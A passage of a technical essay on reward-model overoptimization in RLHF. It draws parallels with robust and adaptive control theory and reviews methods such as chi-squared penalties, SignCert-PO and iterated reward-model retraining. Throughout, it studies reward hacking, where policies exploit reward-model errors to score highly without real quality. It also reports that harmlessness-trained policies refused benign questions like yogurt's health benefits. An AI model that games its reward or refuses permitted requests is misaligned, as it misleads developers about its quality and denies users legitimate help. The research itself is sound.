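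A more basic weakness is that the allowed set of errors depends only on β and the reference policy, so it is the same whether the reward model learned from a hundred comparisons or a million. Husain and colleagues' theorem also holds for any convex penalty, so every such penalty protects against some set of errors. A penalty should therefore be judged by whether its set includes the errors that reward models actually make.

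### When the data leave out alternatives

A reward model is least reliable on responses that are rare in its data. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that the KL penalty is too weak in this situation. In their example, the policy chooses among four responses. The reference policy gives a₀ half the time, a₁ and a₂ with probability 1/(2n) each, and a₃ otherwise, where n is the number of comparisons. Response a₀ is worth 0.5 and a₃ is worth 0. One of a₁ and a₂ is worth 1 and the other 0, but there is a substantial chance that neither appears in the data, in which case the reward model has no basis for distinguishing them.

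Suppose its guess is wrong with n = 1,000. A policy that always gave a₀ would earn 0.5, and the data are enough to show that a₀ is decent. But with β = 0.03, the KL-penalized policy gives the worthless response more than 99.9% of the time. A stronger penalty helps, but it also keeps more probability on a₃. Even with the best β, about 0.15, the policy earns 0.03 less than it would by always giving a₀.

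Huang and colleagues add a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence:

χ²(π ‖ π₀) = ½ E_π₀[(π/π₀ − 1)²]

With both penalties at β = 0.03, the policy gives the worthless response only 0.8% of the time and falls 0.004 short. The difference comes from how much each penalty lets a response's probability grow. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the probability can grow by a factor of up to about exp(R/β) under the KL penalty, but only about 1 + R/β under the mixed penalty.

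The chi-squared divergence also fits the statistical problem better. Let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error on the reference policy's responses. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, its average absolute error on the responses of another policy π is at most

ε √C, where C = E_π[π/π₀] = 1 + 2χ²(π ‖ π₀)

The coverage coefficient C measures how well the reference policy's responses cover those of π. It is 1 for the reference policy and 1/p for a policy that always gives the same response, where p is that response's probability under the reference policy. Penalizing the chi-squared divergence therefore penalizes a quantity that bounds how much the error can grow as the policy moves away from the reference. KL divergence has no such general relationship with the mean squared error.

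The resulting method, χPO, differs from DPO mainly in one line. Where DPO uses log(π/π₀), χPO uses π/π₀ + log(π/π₀), and it also clips extreme values. Its guarantee compares the trained policy with any other policy π*. If β suits π*, then with probability at least 1 − δ the trained policy's true reward falls short of that of π* by at most a constant times

V exp(2R) √(C log(N/δ)/n)

Here C is the coverage coefficient of π*, N is the number of policies the method can choose from, and V bounds the differences between the rewards that those policies imply. The shortfall is small if the data cover π* well, even if they cover other policies badly. Since C = 1 for the reference policy, the trained policy cannot be much worse than the reference policy given enough data.

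The proof assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the compared responses came from the reference policy, and that the policy network can represent the optimum. The proof would not cover a straight-line rule for length. Like PET's bound, the guarantee contains a factor that grows exponentially with the range of rewards, and the best β depends on quantities the developer doesn't know. Huang and colleagues also show that without the Bradley-Terry assumption, no method can match every well-covered policy in this way.

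They tested χPO on summarization with a model of 1 billion parameters. GPT-4o judged how often each method's summaries beat a baseline.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The best results of the two methods are practically the same, but χPO works across a much wider range of settings. Its win rate at β = 0.05 still fell by 8.5 points with longer training. The comparison at equal β also somewhat favors χPO, because it adds a second penalty to the KL penalty, and its policies had much lower KL divergence for the same β.

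### Errors with heavy tails

The KL penalty offers no protection if extreme overestimates are common enough. This happens when the error D is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of D exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than any exponential exp(−tx) with t > 0. E_π₀[exp(D/β)] is then infinite for every β, so no constant can bring the error into the allowed set, and the guarantee fails however strong the penalty is.

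Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence. Such a policy only has to give responses with a proxy reward above some high threshold t slightly more often, with total probability g/t. These responses raise the average by about g or more, while the KL divergence approaches zero as t grows.

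For example, suppose the proxy reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³, and the policy gives responses with a reward above a million once in every 100,000 prompts. These responses add at least 10 points to the average proxy reward, but the KL divergence is only 0.0003. If the proxy reward were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the same divergence could raise the average by at most 0.024, by the square-root law.

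Limiting the KL divergence doesn't prevent a policy from earning a very high proxy reward with almost no change in true quality. Kwa and colleagues prove that if true quality is light-tailed, its average must approach the reference policy's as the KL divergence approaches zero. Users would almost always see ordinary answers, despite the high reward the developer sees.

Light-tailed error is safe if it is also independent of true quality. The KL-penalized policy multiplies each response's probability by exp(r/β). When r is true quality plus an error, exp(r/β) is the product of a factor for quality and a factor for the error. If the two are independent, the error's factor doesn't affect the distribution of true quality, which improves as much as it would with a perfect reward model at the same β. Kwa and colleagues prove that average true quality then grows without limit as β approaches zero,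 as long as true quality has no upper limit.

Independence is a strong assumption that an unbiased reward model may not satisfy. In another of their examples, true quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model scores very good and very bad responses exactly, but its scores for responses with true quality between −1 and 1 have a random error with a standard deviation of 2. Selecting for ever higher scores then picks mediocre responses with large positive errors, and average true quality never rises above 1.

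Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Scores for 16,000 texts written by a language model looked approximately normal. The smaller model's scores for random token sequences also looked approximately normal, while the larger model's were ambiguous. They then searched for sequences that the larger model scored highly. The best one was so improbable that outputting it just 1% of the time would produce a KL divergence of 13, and doing so would raise the average proxy reward by less than 0.03.

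This is the opposite of the heavy-tailed case, although a more powerful search might have found worse exploits. It suggests that heavy tails are not the usual cause of overoptimization. Kwa and colleagues think the fall in gold reward that Gao and colleagues measured came from dependence between error and quality. The length example shows this dependence, because the responses with the most undeserved reward are also too long.

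### Making the penalty depend on uncertainty

The opponent in the KL penalty knows the reference policy but not how reliable each score is. The pessimistic score of Hahami and colleagues, −β log E_p[exp(−r/β)], supplies that information through p, the distribution over a response's possible rewards. An ensemble can provide p, as can a Bayesian version of the reward model's last layer. The same framework also yields an optimistic score:

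β log E_p[exp(r/β)]

The optimistic formula comes from a standard Bayesian interpretation of KL-penalized reinforcement learning, in which higher rewards make a response exponentially more likely to count as optimal. Averaging over the uncertainty raises the score of an uncertain response. So being Bayesian about the reward model doesn't by itself prevent overoptimization, and in this form makes it worse. The pessimistic formula comes from a game in which an opponent can change p but incurs a penalty of β times the KL divergence. It is the risk-averse objective from control theory, with cost replaced by negative reward.

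Suppose eight of ten ensemble members give a response 2 points and the other two give it −1. The mean is 1.4. With β = 1, the optimistic score is 1.79. The pessimistic score is 0.43 because it weights the two low scores heavily.

The uncertainty-weighted rule approximates the pessimistic score. It is exact for normal distributions but becomes inaccurate when β is small. With β = 0.25 in this example, the exact score is −0.60, but the approximation gives −1.48, which is lower than any member's score. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the approximation for small ensembles, because a single low score can strongly affect the exact formula. Neither formula is very precise with few members, since a variance estimated from five members has a relative error of about 71%.

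The coefficient β limits how far the policy moves and also sets the opponent's penalty. For simplicity, Hahami and colleagues use one value for both purposes, but they note that the values could differ. A developer who wanted to move far from the reference policy while being only moderately cautious about the rewards would need separate values. The method also requires p to reflect the reward model's real uncertainty, which ordinary training on comparisons doesn't ensure. For heavy-tailed distributions, Hahami and colleagues suggest using low quantiles of the reward because the exponential average becomes unstable.

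### Keeping the reference policy's faults

The KL penalty penalizes departures from the reference policy equally whether that policy was right or wrong. *Reward Shaping for Inference-Time Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a political question. The reference policy gives a left-leaning answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the neutral answer at 2 and the left-leaning one at 1, and the reward model matches these values exactly. With β = 1, the optimized policy still gives the left-leaning answer 77% of the time, and the user's average utility is 1.23.

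In terms of the opponent, the KL penalty guards against the reward model overrating the neutral answer by up to 2.3 points. The reward model makes no such error in this example, so the penalty only preserves the reference policy's bias.

Wang and colleagues propose exaggerating the user's preferences. If the developer scores the answers 0 and 3 instead of 1 and 2, the policy gives the neutral answer 69% of the time and the average utility rises to 1.69. With two answers, this is equivalent to dividing β by three, so the limit on the neutral answer's overestimate falls from 2.3 points to 0.77.

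With more responses, the best way to exaggerate the scores is not equivalent to just lowering β. Wang and colleagues limit the scores to between 0 and some maximum B, because unlimited rewards encourage reward hacking. They prove that, within this limit, the best scores are B for every response whose utility is above a threshold and 0 for every response below it. The threshold equals the average utility of the resulting policy, and the developer can estimate it from responses sampled from the reference policy. The policy therefore gets no more reward for a response far above the threshold than for one just above it.

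Their experiments apply a smoother version of this rule during text generation, without retraining the model. Averaged across the tests, the resulting responses won or tied against those of every competing method more than 66% of the time, with GPT-4 as the judge. However, the theorem assumes that the learned reward model matches the user's utility. If the reward model scores a bad response above the threshold, the rule gives that response the full score B.

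## Measuring how much reward-model error can be tolerated

The KL penalty protects a policy against a particular set of reward-model errors, but the developer doesn't know whether the real errors belong to that set. A robustness margin is the size of the smallest error that would make a finished design fail. Gain and phase margins measure this for a feedback loop with one input. With several inputs, errors that are harmless separately can cause failure together, so control engineers needed a new calculation.

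### Safe one at a time, unstable together

Doyle (1979), in *Robustness of multiloop linear feedback systems*, extended the classical tools to systems with several loops. Doyle's example of what can go wrong is a simplified spinning satellite with two inputs, which NASA's *Multi-loop Disk Margins* (2025) works through with numbers. If the real inputs act with f₁ and f₂ times their modeled strength, the loop's behavior depends on the roots of

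s² + (f₁ + f₂)s + f₁f₂ + 100(1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)

The loop is stable when both coefficients are positive. If f₂ = 1, the last term vanishes, and the loop is stable for every positive f₁. Likewise, if f₁ = 1, it is stable for every positive f₂. Each loop tested alone therefore has an infinite gain margin, and its phase margin is 90 degrees. But with f₁ = 0.9 and f₂ = 1.1, the constant term is 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, and the satellite is unstable. The instability comes from errors in opposite directions, since the loop remains stable if both inputs are 10% too strong or both are 10% too weak.

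NASA also gives a milder example, with a fast inner loop and a slower outer loop. The guaranteed phase margins are 63 and 64 degrees when one loop varies at a time, and 46 degrees when both vary together. Making the outer loop three times as fast reduces these margins to 43, 34 and 21 degrees.

### The smallest destabilizing error

To handle simultaneous errors, engineers redraw the system as a loop of two parts: M, which contains everything they know, and Δ, which contains all the errors. The small-gain theorem, which George Zames proved in 1966, states that if M and Δ are each stable, the loop is stable whenever

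‖M‖∞ × ‖Δ‖∞ < 1

With several signals, the H-infinity norm is the peak over all frequencies of the largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which a matrix can lengthen a vector. According to Safonov and Fan, control theorists in 1975 still considered the theorem an exotic tool for nonlinear systems.

For linear systems, the limit is exact if Δ can be any stable system, because some error of size 1/‖M‖∞ destabilizes the loop. But engineers usually know more about Δ than that it is stable. If two actuators have separate faults, for example, Δ is diagonal, and MIT OpenCourseWare describes the small-gain condition as "far from necessary" for errors with this kind of structure.

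The difference can be large. In the system from Lehtomaki and colleagues in which one input affects the other's state 50 times too strongly, ‖M‖∞ is about 14.4, so the theorem guarantees stability only for errors below 7%. This limit is right if signals can leak from one channel into the other. But if each channel can only have its own gain error, the loop stays stable until an error reaches 200%, which is enough to reverse the sign of the input.

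In 1982 Doyle introduced the structured singular value, written μ, to make use of such knowledge. Packard and Doyle (1993), in *The Complex Structured Singular Value*, define it as

μ(M) = 1 / (size of the smallest allowed Δ for which det(I − MΔ) = 0)

The size of Δ is its largest singular value, and a zero determinant means that signals can circulate in the loop without outside input. If no allowed Δ makes the determinant zero, μ is zero. The size of the smallest destabilizing error of the given structure is the reciprocal of μ's peak over all frequencies. For separate gain errors, the peak is 0.5 in the example from Lehtomaki and colleagues and √101, or about 10.05, in the satellite, which therefore tolerates errors up to just under 10%.

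Calculating μ exactly is hard in general, so engineers compute bounds. The largest singular value of M is an upper bound, and they can tighten it by changing the signals' units. At zero frequency, M in the system from Lehtomaki and colleagues has entries 0.5, 12.5, 0 and 0.5 (ignoring signs). A change of units can make the 12.5 as small as desired without affecting a separate gain error in either channel, so the bound approaches 0.5. Safonov and Fan note that the best choice of units gives the exact value of μ when there are at most three separate complex errors.

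*Performance and robustness analysis for structured uncertainty* (Doyle, Wall and Stein, 1982) also uses μ to measure how well a loop performs when its model is wrong, by treating the performance requirement as an additional, fictitious error. This brings μ closer to measuring error tolerance, which concerns the quality of the outcome rather than stability.

### A radius for each response

The nearest counterpart in preference learning applies to a single training step. In many reinforcement learning methods, the policy generates several responses to the same prompt, and the reward model scores each one. A response's advantage A is its score minus the group's average. The update makes the response more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative, so an error in the reward model is most harmful when it reverses the sign of A.

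Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, therefore calculate how much the reward model would have to change before the sign flipped. They call this the certified sign-preservation radius. It has a simple formula if only the last layer, or head, can change. The head multiplies the network's internal features h by weights w and adds a constant, which cancels when we subtract the average. With h̄ for the group's average features,

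A = wᵀ(h − h̄)

Changing the weights by δ changes A by δᵀ(h − h̄). For a given size of δ, this change is largest when δ points along h − h̄, and it then equals ‖δ‖ × ‖h − h̄‖. The sign can flip once this reaches |A|, so

radius = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖

Suppose the features are accuracy x and length y, and the reward model is the straight-line rule x + 0.5y from the earlier example. The policy writes four responses. The table describes two of them, and the other two are both at (−1, −2), so each feature averages zero across the four.

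| Response | Features (x, y) | Advantage | Distance from average | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Long | (0, 4) | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |

The reward model gives the accurate response and the long response the same score. Their true quality, x − y²/2, is 2 for the accurate response and −8 for the long one, and the group average is −3, so training should reinforce the accurate response and suppress the long one. The long response's advantage has the wrong sign. It also has the smaller radius, and its advantage disappears if the credit for length falls from 0.5 to 0.

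### Reweighting the update

Ono and colleagues' training method, SignCert-PO, gives each response the worst advantage it could have if the head's weights were off by up to ε:

adjusted advantage = (1 − ε/radius) × A

With ε = 0.4, the accurate response keeps 60% of its advantage and the long one keeps 20%. With ε = 0.6, the long response's advantage becomes −0.4, so training suppresses it. The same rule can reinforce a response that scores slightly below average.

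For each batch of responses, the method sets ε so that a fixed fraction, between 10% and 50% in the experiments, have a radius below ε and change sign. It doesn't need extra reward models or the original preference data, and it adds almost no training time.

The calculation assumes a different worst case for each response. Reducing the credit for accuracy hurts the accurate response most, and reducing the credit for length hurts the long one most, but no single error of size ε can do both in full. This makes the method more cautious than using one worst case for the whole group. Testing control loops one at a time, by contrast, is too optimistic. Ono and colleagues point out that taking the worst case of the group's total advantage would be useless, because advantages always sum to zero.

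### Results on summaries and instructions

The experiments follow Gao and colleagues' synthetic design. The policies summarized Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset or followed instructions from AlpacaFarm, a benchmark for preference learning. They came from two open model families, Pythia and Qwen2.5, and each proxy reward model was the same size as its policy. The gold model was an 8-billion-parameter reward model for the two smaller policies and GPT-4.1 Nano for the two larger ones.

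Dr.GRPO is the same reinforcement learning method without the reweighting. UWO uses an ensemble of three reward models, BSPO discourages behavior that the reference policy would rarely produce, and AdvPO uses a confidence region around one reward model. The table shows the percentage of the time that the gold model preferred each policy's responses to the dataset's reference responses.

| Task and policy | Before training | Dr.GRPO | UWO | BSPO | AdvPO | SignCert-PO |
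|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 6.1 | 40.4 | 47.0 | 60.0 |
| TL;DR, Qwen 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 59.6 | 78.3 | 58.1 | 66.0 |
| TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 38.1 | 50.0 | 69.1 | 72.0 |
| TL;DR, Qwen 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 81.8 | 63.1 | 90.0 | 91.2 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 | 31.3 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 46.9 | 43.8 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

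SignCert-PO won clearly in two of the six settings, Pythia 1B on TL;DR and Qwen 1.5B on AlpacaFarm. In three others it led by 1 to 3 points, which is not much given that results varied between runs and several baselines ran only once. With Qwen 1.5B on TL;DR it lost to BSPO by 12 points and did no better than ordinary training.

The large gain for Pythia 1B does not seem to depend on the choice of gold model. Gemma 3, a judge from an unrelated family, gave lower win rates but ranked the methods in the same order, with SignCert-PO at 43.7% and AdvPO at 25.1%. Part of the gain comes from avoiding a late collapse. Ordinary training reached 55.8% before falling to 21.0%, while SignCert-PO peaked at 62.1% and ended at 60.0%. If ordinary training were stopped at its peak, it would be only about 4 points below SignCert-PO's final result.

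SignCert-PO also failed in some additional tests with Pythia 1B. With a very weak KL penalty (β = 0.001), the gold reward collapsed with or without the reweighting. With a reward model trained on 2.3 million comparisons, 20 times the usual number, ordinary training reached 64%, while SignCert-PO reached 43% to 56% depending on the setting. Ono and colleagues believe this reward model was overfitted.

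Another test used weights that depended only on |A|, not on the distance between a response's features and the average. This rule reached 54.3%, so most of the improvement over ordinary training comes from giving less weight to responses that the reward model scores close to average.

### Is the radius a margin?

The radius resembles 1/μ because both give the smallest error of a specified kind that changes a result from good to bad. The formula is exact for changes to the head's weights at one training step, but a developer who wants to know how much reward-model error a policy can tolerate needs a broader guarantee.

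If the rest of the network can also be wrong, a smaller change may be enough to flip the sign. Ono and colleagues prove that, to a first approximation, the radius for the head is at least as large as the radius for all the parameters. The head's radius can therefore overstate the tolerable error, which a margin should never do. It is still useful for ranking responses. When the researchers added random noise to the whole reward model, responses with a larger radius kept their sign more often, with a rank correlation of 0.72.

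Neither version covers features that the network never learned, a limit that AdvPO's confidence region shares.

The formula also measures how strongly the reward model favors a feature, not whether that preference is correct. Because A equals wᵀ(h − h̄), doubling a response's distance from the average in the same direction also doubles its advantage, so the radius stays the same. In the length example, with the proxy x + ey, a response that differs from its group only in length has a radius of e. This is 0.5 at the first training step and remains 0.5 after the policy has become worse than the reference policy. If the reward model gave length four times as much undeserved credit, the radius would be four times as large, so the mistake would look more robust.

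To turn the radius into a guarantee, a developer would have to know how far the learned weights are from weights that reflect human preferences. Nobody knows this distance, and such weights may not exist. The batch rule for ε doesn't estimate it, since it reverses the same fraction of signs regardless of how good the reward model is. On TL;DR, the best fraction was 40% for Pythia 1B and 10% for Qwen 1.5B, and at 10% Pythia did no better than with ordinary training. Ono and colleagues chose these settings, and those of the other methods, by the gold model's win rate, which developers don't have in practice.

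With access to the preference data, the method could allow for larger errors in directions that the data cover poorly, as AdvPO does. That would make ε more meaningful, but the guarantee would still apply to only one step at a time, whereas a robustness margin in control engineering holds for as long as the control loop runs.

### Accuracy on held-out comparisons

Developers often judge a reward model by its accuracy on held-out comparisons. That accuracy is an average over responses collected before optimization, so it can hide a rare error that optimization will make common.

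Suppose 1% of the reference policy's responses have a serious flaw, and the reward model scores these 5 points above all the others. It ranks pairs of two flawed or two sound responses correctly, and the score differences within those pairs are small. Only about 2% of random pairs contain one flawed and one sound response, so the reward model's accuracy is about 98%. With a KL penalty coefficient of 1, optimization multiplies the odds of a flawed response by e⁵, or about 148, which raises its probability from 1% to 60%. On pairs of the new policy's responses, the same reward model is right only 52% of the time.

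Ono and colleagues measured a similar decline. On TL;DR with Pythia 1B, the proxy's agreement with the gold model on the policy's own responses dropped toward chance level (50%) as ordinary training moved the policy away from the reference. With SignCert-PO, agreement stayed around 60%.

*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) found that policies trained to put harmlessness first refused to answer questions such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training scored these refusals positively, while a second reward model not used in training scored them negatively. The problem did not arise on a dataset of truly harmful requests, where refusing is correct.

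Accuracy also depends only on the order of the scores, but the gaps between them affect the optimized policy. In the example with the flawed responses, if those responses led by 1 point instead of 5, accuracy would still be 98%, but the policy would produce them less than 3% of the time. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) accordingly records the variance of each reward model's scores and its accuracy, measured separately on the initial policy's responses and on responses from an existing dataset.

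Benchmark scores are a somewhat better guide to which reward models to avoid. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that low scores were a rough sign of poor results in reinforcement learning, but reward models scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 produced similarly good policies. Results were significantly worse when the reward model and the policy came from different base models or when their training prompts differed. When the base models differed, even top-scoring reward models often failed to improve the policy.

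Measuring accuracy on the optimized policy's own responses removes the mismatch, but accuracy there can be high simply because the policy has barely changed. For Qwen 1.5B on TL;DR, raising the fraction of reversed signs from 10% to 50% increased the proxy's average accuracy during training from 67% to 72% but lowered the policy's final win rate from 66% to 54%.

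## Updating the reward model while the policy trains

A reward model becomes less accurate as the policy moves away from the responses that annotators compared. The natural fix is to collect new comparisons of the policy's current responses and retrain the reward model on them. Control engineers used the same idea for plants they did not know well. An adaptive controller keeps re-estimating the plant, or its own gains, while it runs.

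### Adaptive control

*A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) describes the basic method of adaptive control as certainty equivalence applied to estimated parameters instead of an estimated state. Estimating and controlling at the same time makes the whole system nonlinear, even if the plant is linear. Researchers therefore concentrated on proving stability and left optimality for later.

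In a simple version, the engineer chooses a target model, which gives the output z* that a command v should produce. The controller sets the input from the command and the measured output z, using two adjustable gains a and k:

u = av − kz

da/dt = −v(z − z*), dk/dt = z(z − z*)

If the output is positive and above its target, for example, k rises and the feedback pulls the output down. By the end of the 1970s, several groups had proved that such rules bring the output to its target even when the plant's parameters are unknown. The proofs assumed no disturbances and a known relative degree, which is the number of poles of the plant's transfer function minus the number of zeros. For a plant modeled as first-order, this means that its phase lag never exceeds 90 degrees, but real plants lag more than that at high frequencies.

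### The Rohrs counterexample

In *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1982), Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues showed what happens when these assumptions fail. They revised their account in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1985). The designer in their example models the plant as 2/(s + 1). The real plant has an extra factor, 229/(s² + 30s + 229), which is fast, well damped and has almost no effect at low frequencies. The target model is 3/(s + 3), and the right gains for the modeled plant are a = 1.5 and k = 1. If the gains stay fixed, the real loop is stable for every k from 0 to 17, so the right controller has a gain margin of 17.

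Adaptation can use up all of that margin. Suppose the command is zero and the measurement has a constant offset d. The target output is then zero, and the rule for k becomes dk/dt = z². This is never negative, so k can only rise. If it rises slowly, z is close to d/(1 + 2k), which gives

(1 + 2k)³ = (1 + 2k₀)³ + 6d²t

where k₀ is the starting value. With d = 3 and k₀ = 0.65, as in one of the 1985 simulations, k reaches 17 after about 800 seconds and the loop becomes unstable. Until then the measurements keep improving, with z falling from 1.3 to 0.09. If the offset is a sensor fault, the real output meanwhile moves from −1.7 to −2.9, away from its target of zero. In the simulation, too, the output looked settled for a long time before the instability.

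The drift also occurred with a constant command and a sinusoidal disturbance, at every frequency that Rohrs and colleagues tried. A smaller disturbance d only delays the failure, by a time proportional to 1/d². The 1982 paper reports instability from an offset of three millionths, but by the formula above, that failure would take about 25 million years. The 1985 simulations, with disturbances between 0.1 and 3, are more believable.

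A fast command can destabilize the loop in a different way. The real plant lags by 180 degrees at 16.1 radians per second, so corrections at that frequency have the wrong sign. A command with a large component at this frequency made the simulated loop unstable, while one at 8 radians per second did not.

The 1982 paper concluded that existing adaptive algorithms were not serious practical alternatives to other methods. The 1985 version accepts them where engineers have a fallback, such as a stable backup controller. *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution* (Anderson, 2005) describes the counterexample as an attempt to disqualify all adaptive control algorithms.

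Karl Johan Åström, in a commentary printed with the 1985 paper, blamed the data instead. A constant command shows only how the plant responds to constant inputs, which is one number, while the controller is adjusting two. In this example, every pair of gains with a = k + 0.5 gives the right steady output. The measurements can't distinguish between these pairs, so a small disturbance can push the gains along the line until the loop fails. Åström warned, "don't fit a model to bad data," and advised varying the command at low frequencies or stopping adaptation when the signals carry too little information.

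### Stopping the drift

A command that varies enough to determine all the parameters is called persistently exciting. Rohrs and colleagues agreed that such a command helps but warned that the tolerable error may still be extremely small. The variation must also be strong at low frequencies, because fast signals can cause instability.

Engineers can also add a dead zone to the adaptation rule, so that adaptation stops whenever the error is below a threshold. *Contraction Metrics in Adaptive Nonlinear Control* (2019) proves that the error then shrinks to the threshold, though not to zero. In the offset example, a threshold of 0.5 stops k at 2.5. With an offset of 18, the same threshold would fail, because k would pass 17 before the error fell below it.

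Leakage adds a term −σk to the rule, which constantly pulls the gain k back toward zero. With σ = 0.1, k again settles at 2.5. *Global Stability Notions to Enhance the Rigor and Robustness of Adaptive Control* (2024) describes leakage as simple and guaranteed to converge when there is no disturbance. The drawbacks are that the estimates become unreliable and that the remaining error depends on the unknown parameter, so the engineer can't calculate it in advance.

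Projection keeps the parameters within limits that the engineer sets beforehand. About thirty years after Rohrs's counterexample, Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013) proved in *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* that projection keeps every signal bounded, for any command, in a class of plants that includes Rohrs's.

### Retraining creates a feedback loop

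The policy cannot change a fixed reward model. Retraining the reward model on the policy's own responses creates a feedback loop, which can be unstable. The example of accuracy and length shows how. True quality is x − y²/2, where x is accuracy and y is how far the length exceeds the ideal, and the reward model is the straight line x + ey. If the reward model is fitted to comparisons between responses whose average y is m, then e = −m. It therefore gives shorter answers a higher reward when the policy's answers are too long on average.

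Suppose each round optimizes the policy with strength s, with a KL penalty measured from the policy at the start of that round. Average length then changes by se, so from the second round on

new m = (1 − s) × old m

The length error shrinks toward zero if s is below 2 and grows if s is above 2. The first reward model comes from the terse responses, with e = 0.5. The table compares ways of dividing a total of 12 units of optimization.

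| Strength per round | Rounds | Final average length | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (no retraining) | 1 | 6 | −6 |
| 3 | 4 | −12 | −60 |
| 3, keeping all old comparisons | 4 | −1 | 11.5 |
| 2 | 6 | −1 | 11.5 |
| 0.5 | 24 | 0 | 12 |

Retraining after steps of 3 is much worse than never retraining, because each new reward model overcorrects. Smaller steps prevent this, and a step of 0.5 has a gain margin of 4. Keeping the old comparisons also helps, because the reward model then responds to the average of all past lengths and changes less each time it is retrained. This is an illustration, and a reward model flexible enough to learn the ideal length would not overcorrect this way.

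### Fresh labels over four rounds

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested repeated retraining with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. In each of four rounds, the latest policy answered 1,000 instructions, and a new proxy model learned from the gold model's labels. The policy had 410 million parameters and the main proxy models had 70 million. Most versions ran with eight random seeds.

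Retraining the reward model helped. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at high divergence, as long as the policy restarted from the reference policy each time. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds gave the best scores. Gains slowed after three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained after four.

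The pooled reward model had four times as much data by the end, so part of its advantage is just quantity. But a version that kept only the latest 1,000 comparisons also clearly improved on the first round, with the same number of labels. Labels are therefore worth more when they come from responses that an optimized policy produces. (This version had only four seeds.)

The starting policy for each round also mattered. When each round continued from the previous policy, overoptimization in the second round did lasting damage, and the average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of entropy, which left the policy's responses too uniform for further training to change much. Starting from a blend of the old starting policy and the trained one worked better, but it did not rescue the worst runs, even with a better reward model.

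### Reweighting old labels

New labels cost money, so Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reuse the old ones. When they retrain the reward model, they multiply the loss on each comparison by

w = π(y₁|x) π(y₂|x) / (π₀(y₁|x) π₀(y₂|x))

where π is the current policy. Responses that have become more likely count for more. If the reward model can't represent true preferences exactly, the best fit for the reference policy's responses differs from the best fit for the current policy's, even with unlimited data. The weights remove that difference. In the length example they would recover e = −m without a single new label.

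This can take a lot of data. Ackermann and colleagues prove an error bound proportional to the largest weight. For normally distributed responses, a KL divergence of K divides the effective number of comparisons by exp(4K), so at K = 2, 100,000 comparisons are worth about 34. In their language model experiments, they therefore raised the weights to the power 0.001. This turns a ratio of e¹⁰⁰ into 1.1, but the theorem doesn't cover weights this close to equal.

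The method still improved the results. In summarization, the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter policy against reference summaries rose from 62.9% with ordinary training to 73.6%, averaged over three seeds. With 6.9 billion parameters, it rose from 64.9% to 79.8%. The gains on a chatbot task were about 3 points.

However, the method also moves the anchor of the KL penalty to the latest policy each time it retrains the reward model. A separate test, with one seed, shows how much each change contributed:

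| Training method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 59.6% |
| Moving anchor, original reward model | 67.5% |
| Moving anchor, reward model reweighted once | 68.6% |
| Moving anchor, reward model reweighted twice | 71.7% |

Most of the improvement comes from the moving anchor. The reweighted reward model adds 1 to 4 points, not much more than the variation between seeds.

Ackermann and colleagues also tested a rival method that collects new responses from the current policy but gives them synthetic labels. It did worse than ordinary training in three of four settings, which suggests that new responses are of little use without new judgments.

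### Training a model for the policy that will exploit it

Both experiments wait for the policy to move before they correct the reward model. The minimax framework of Dann and colleagues tries to anticipate the move. It trains a simulator M̂ of a real environment M to solve

min over M̂: max over π of |V_π(M) − V_π(M̂)|

where V_π is the total reward that policy π earns. The simulator should be accurate for whichever policy would gain or lose most from its mistakes. Dann and colleagues prove that finding this policy is itself an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, in which the reward for each step is the simulator's error on that step. Their method trains such a policy, collects real data where it goes, updates the simulator and repeats, and they prove that the process converges. In continuous control tasks it reduced prediction error in the regions that matter for the policy by a factor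 of 1.5 to 2.2, and policies trained only in the simulator then came close to the best achievable real performance.

For a reward model that scores single responses, the objective becomes the largest gap between true and learned average reward over a set of policies. If the set includes every policy, this gap is the worst error on any response, which nobody can make small, so the set would have to contain only policies that training might reach. Searching for the reward model's errors also requires knowing the true reward of the responses the search finds. Simulators get this data automatically from the environment, but a reward model needs labels from a person or, as in adversarial reward-model training, from a second reward model.

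### Fix by fix

| Control | Preference learning | Evidence in preference learning |
|---|---|---|
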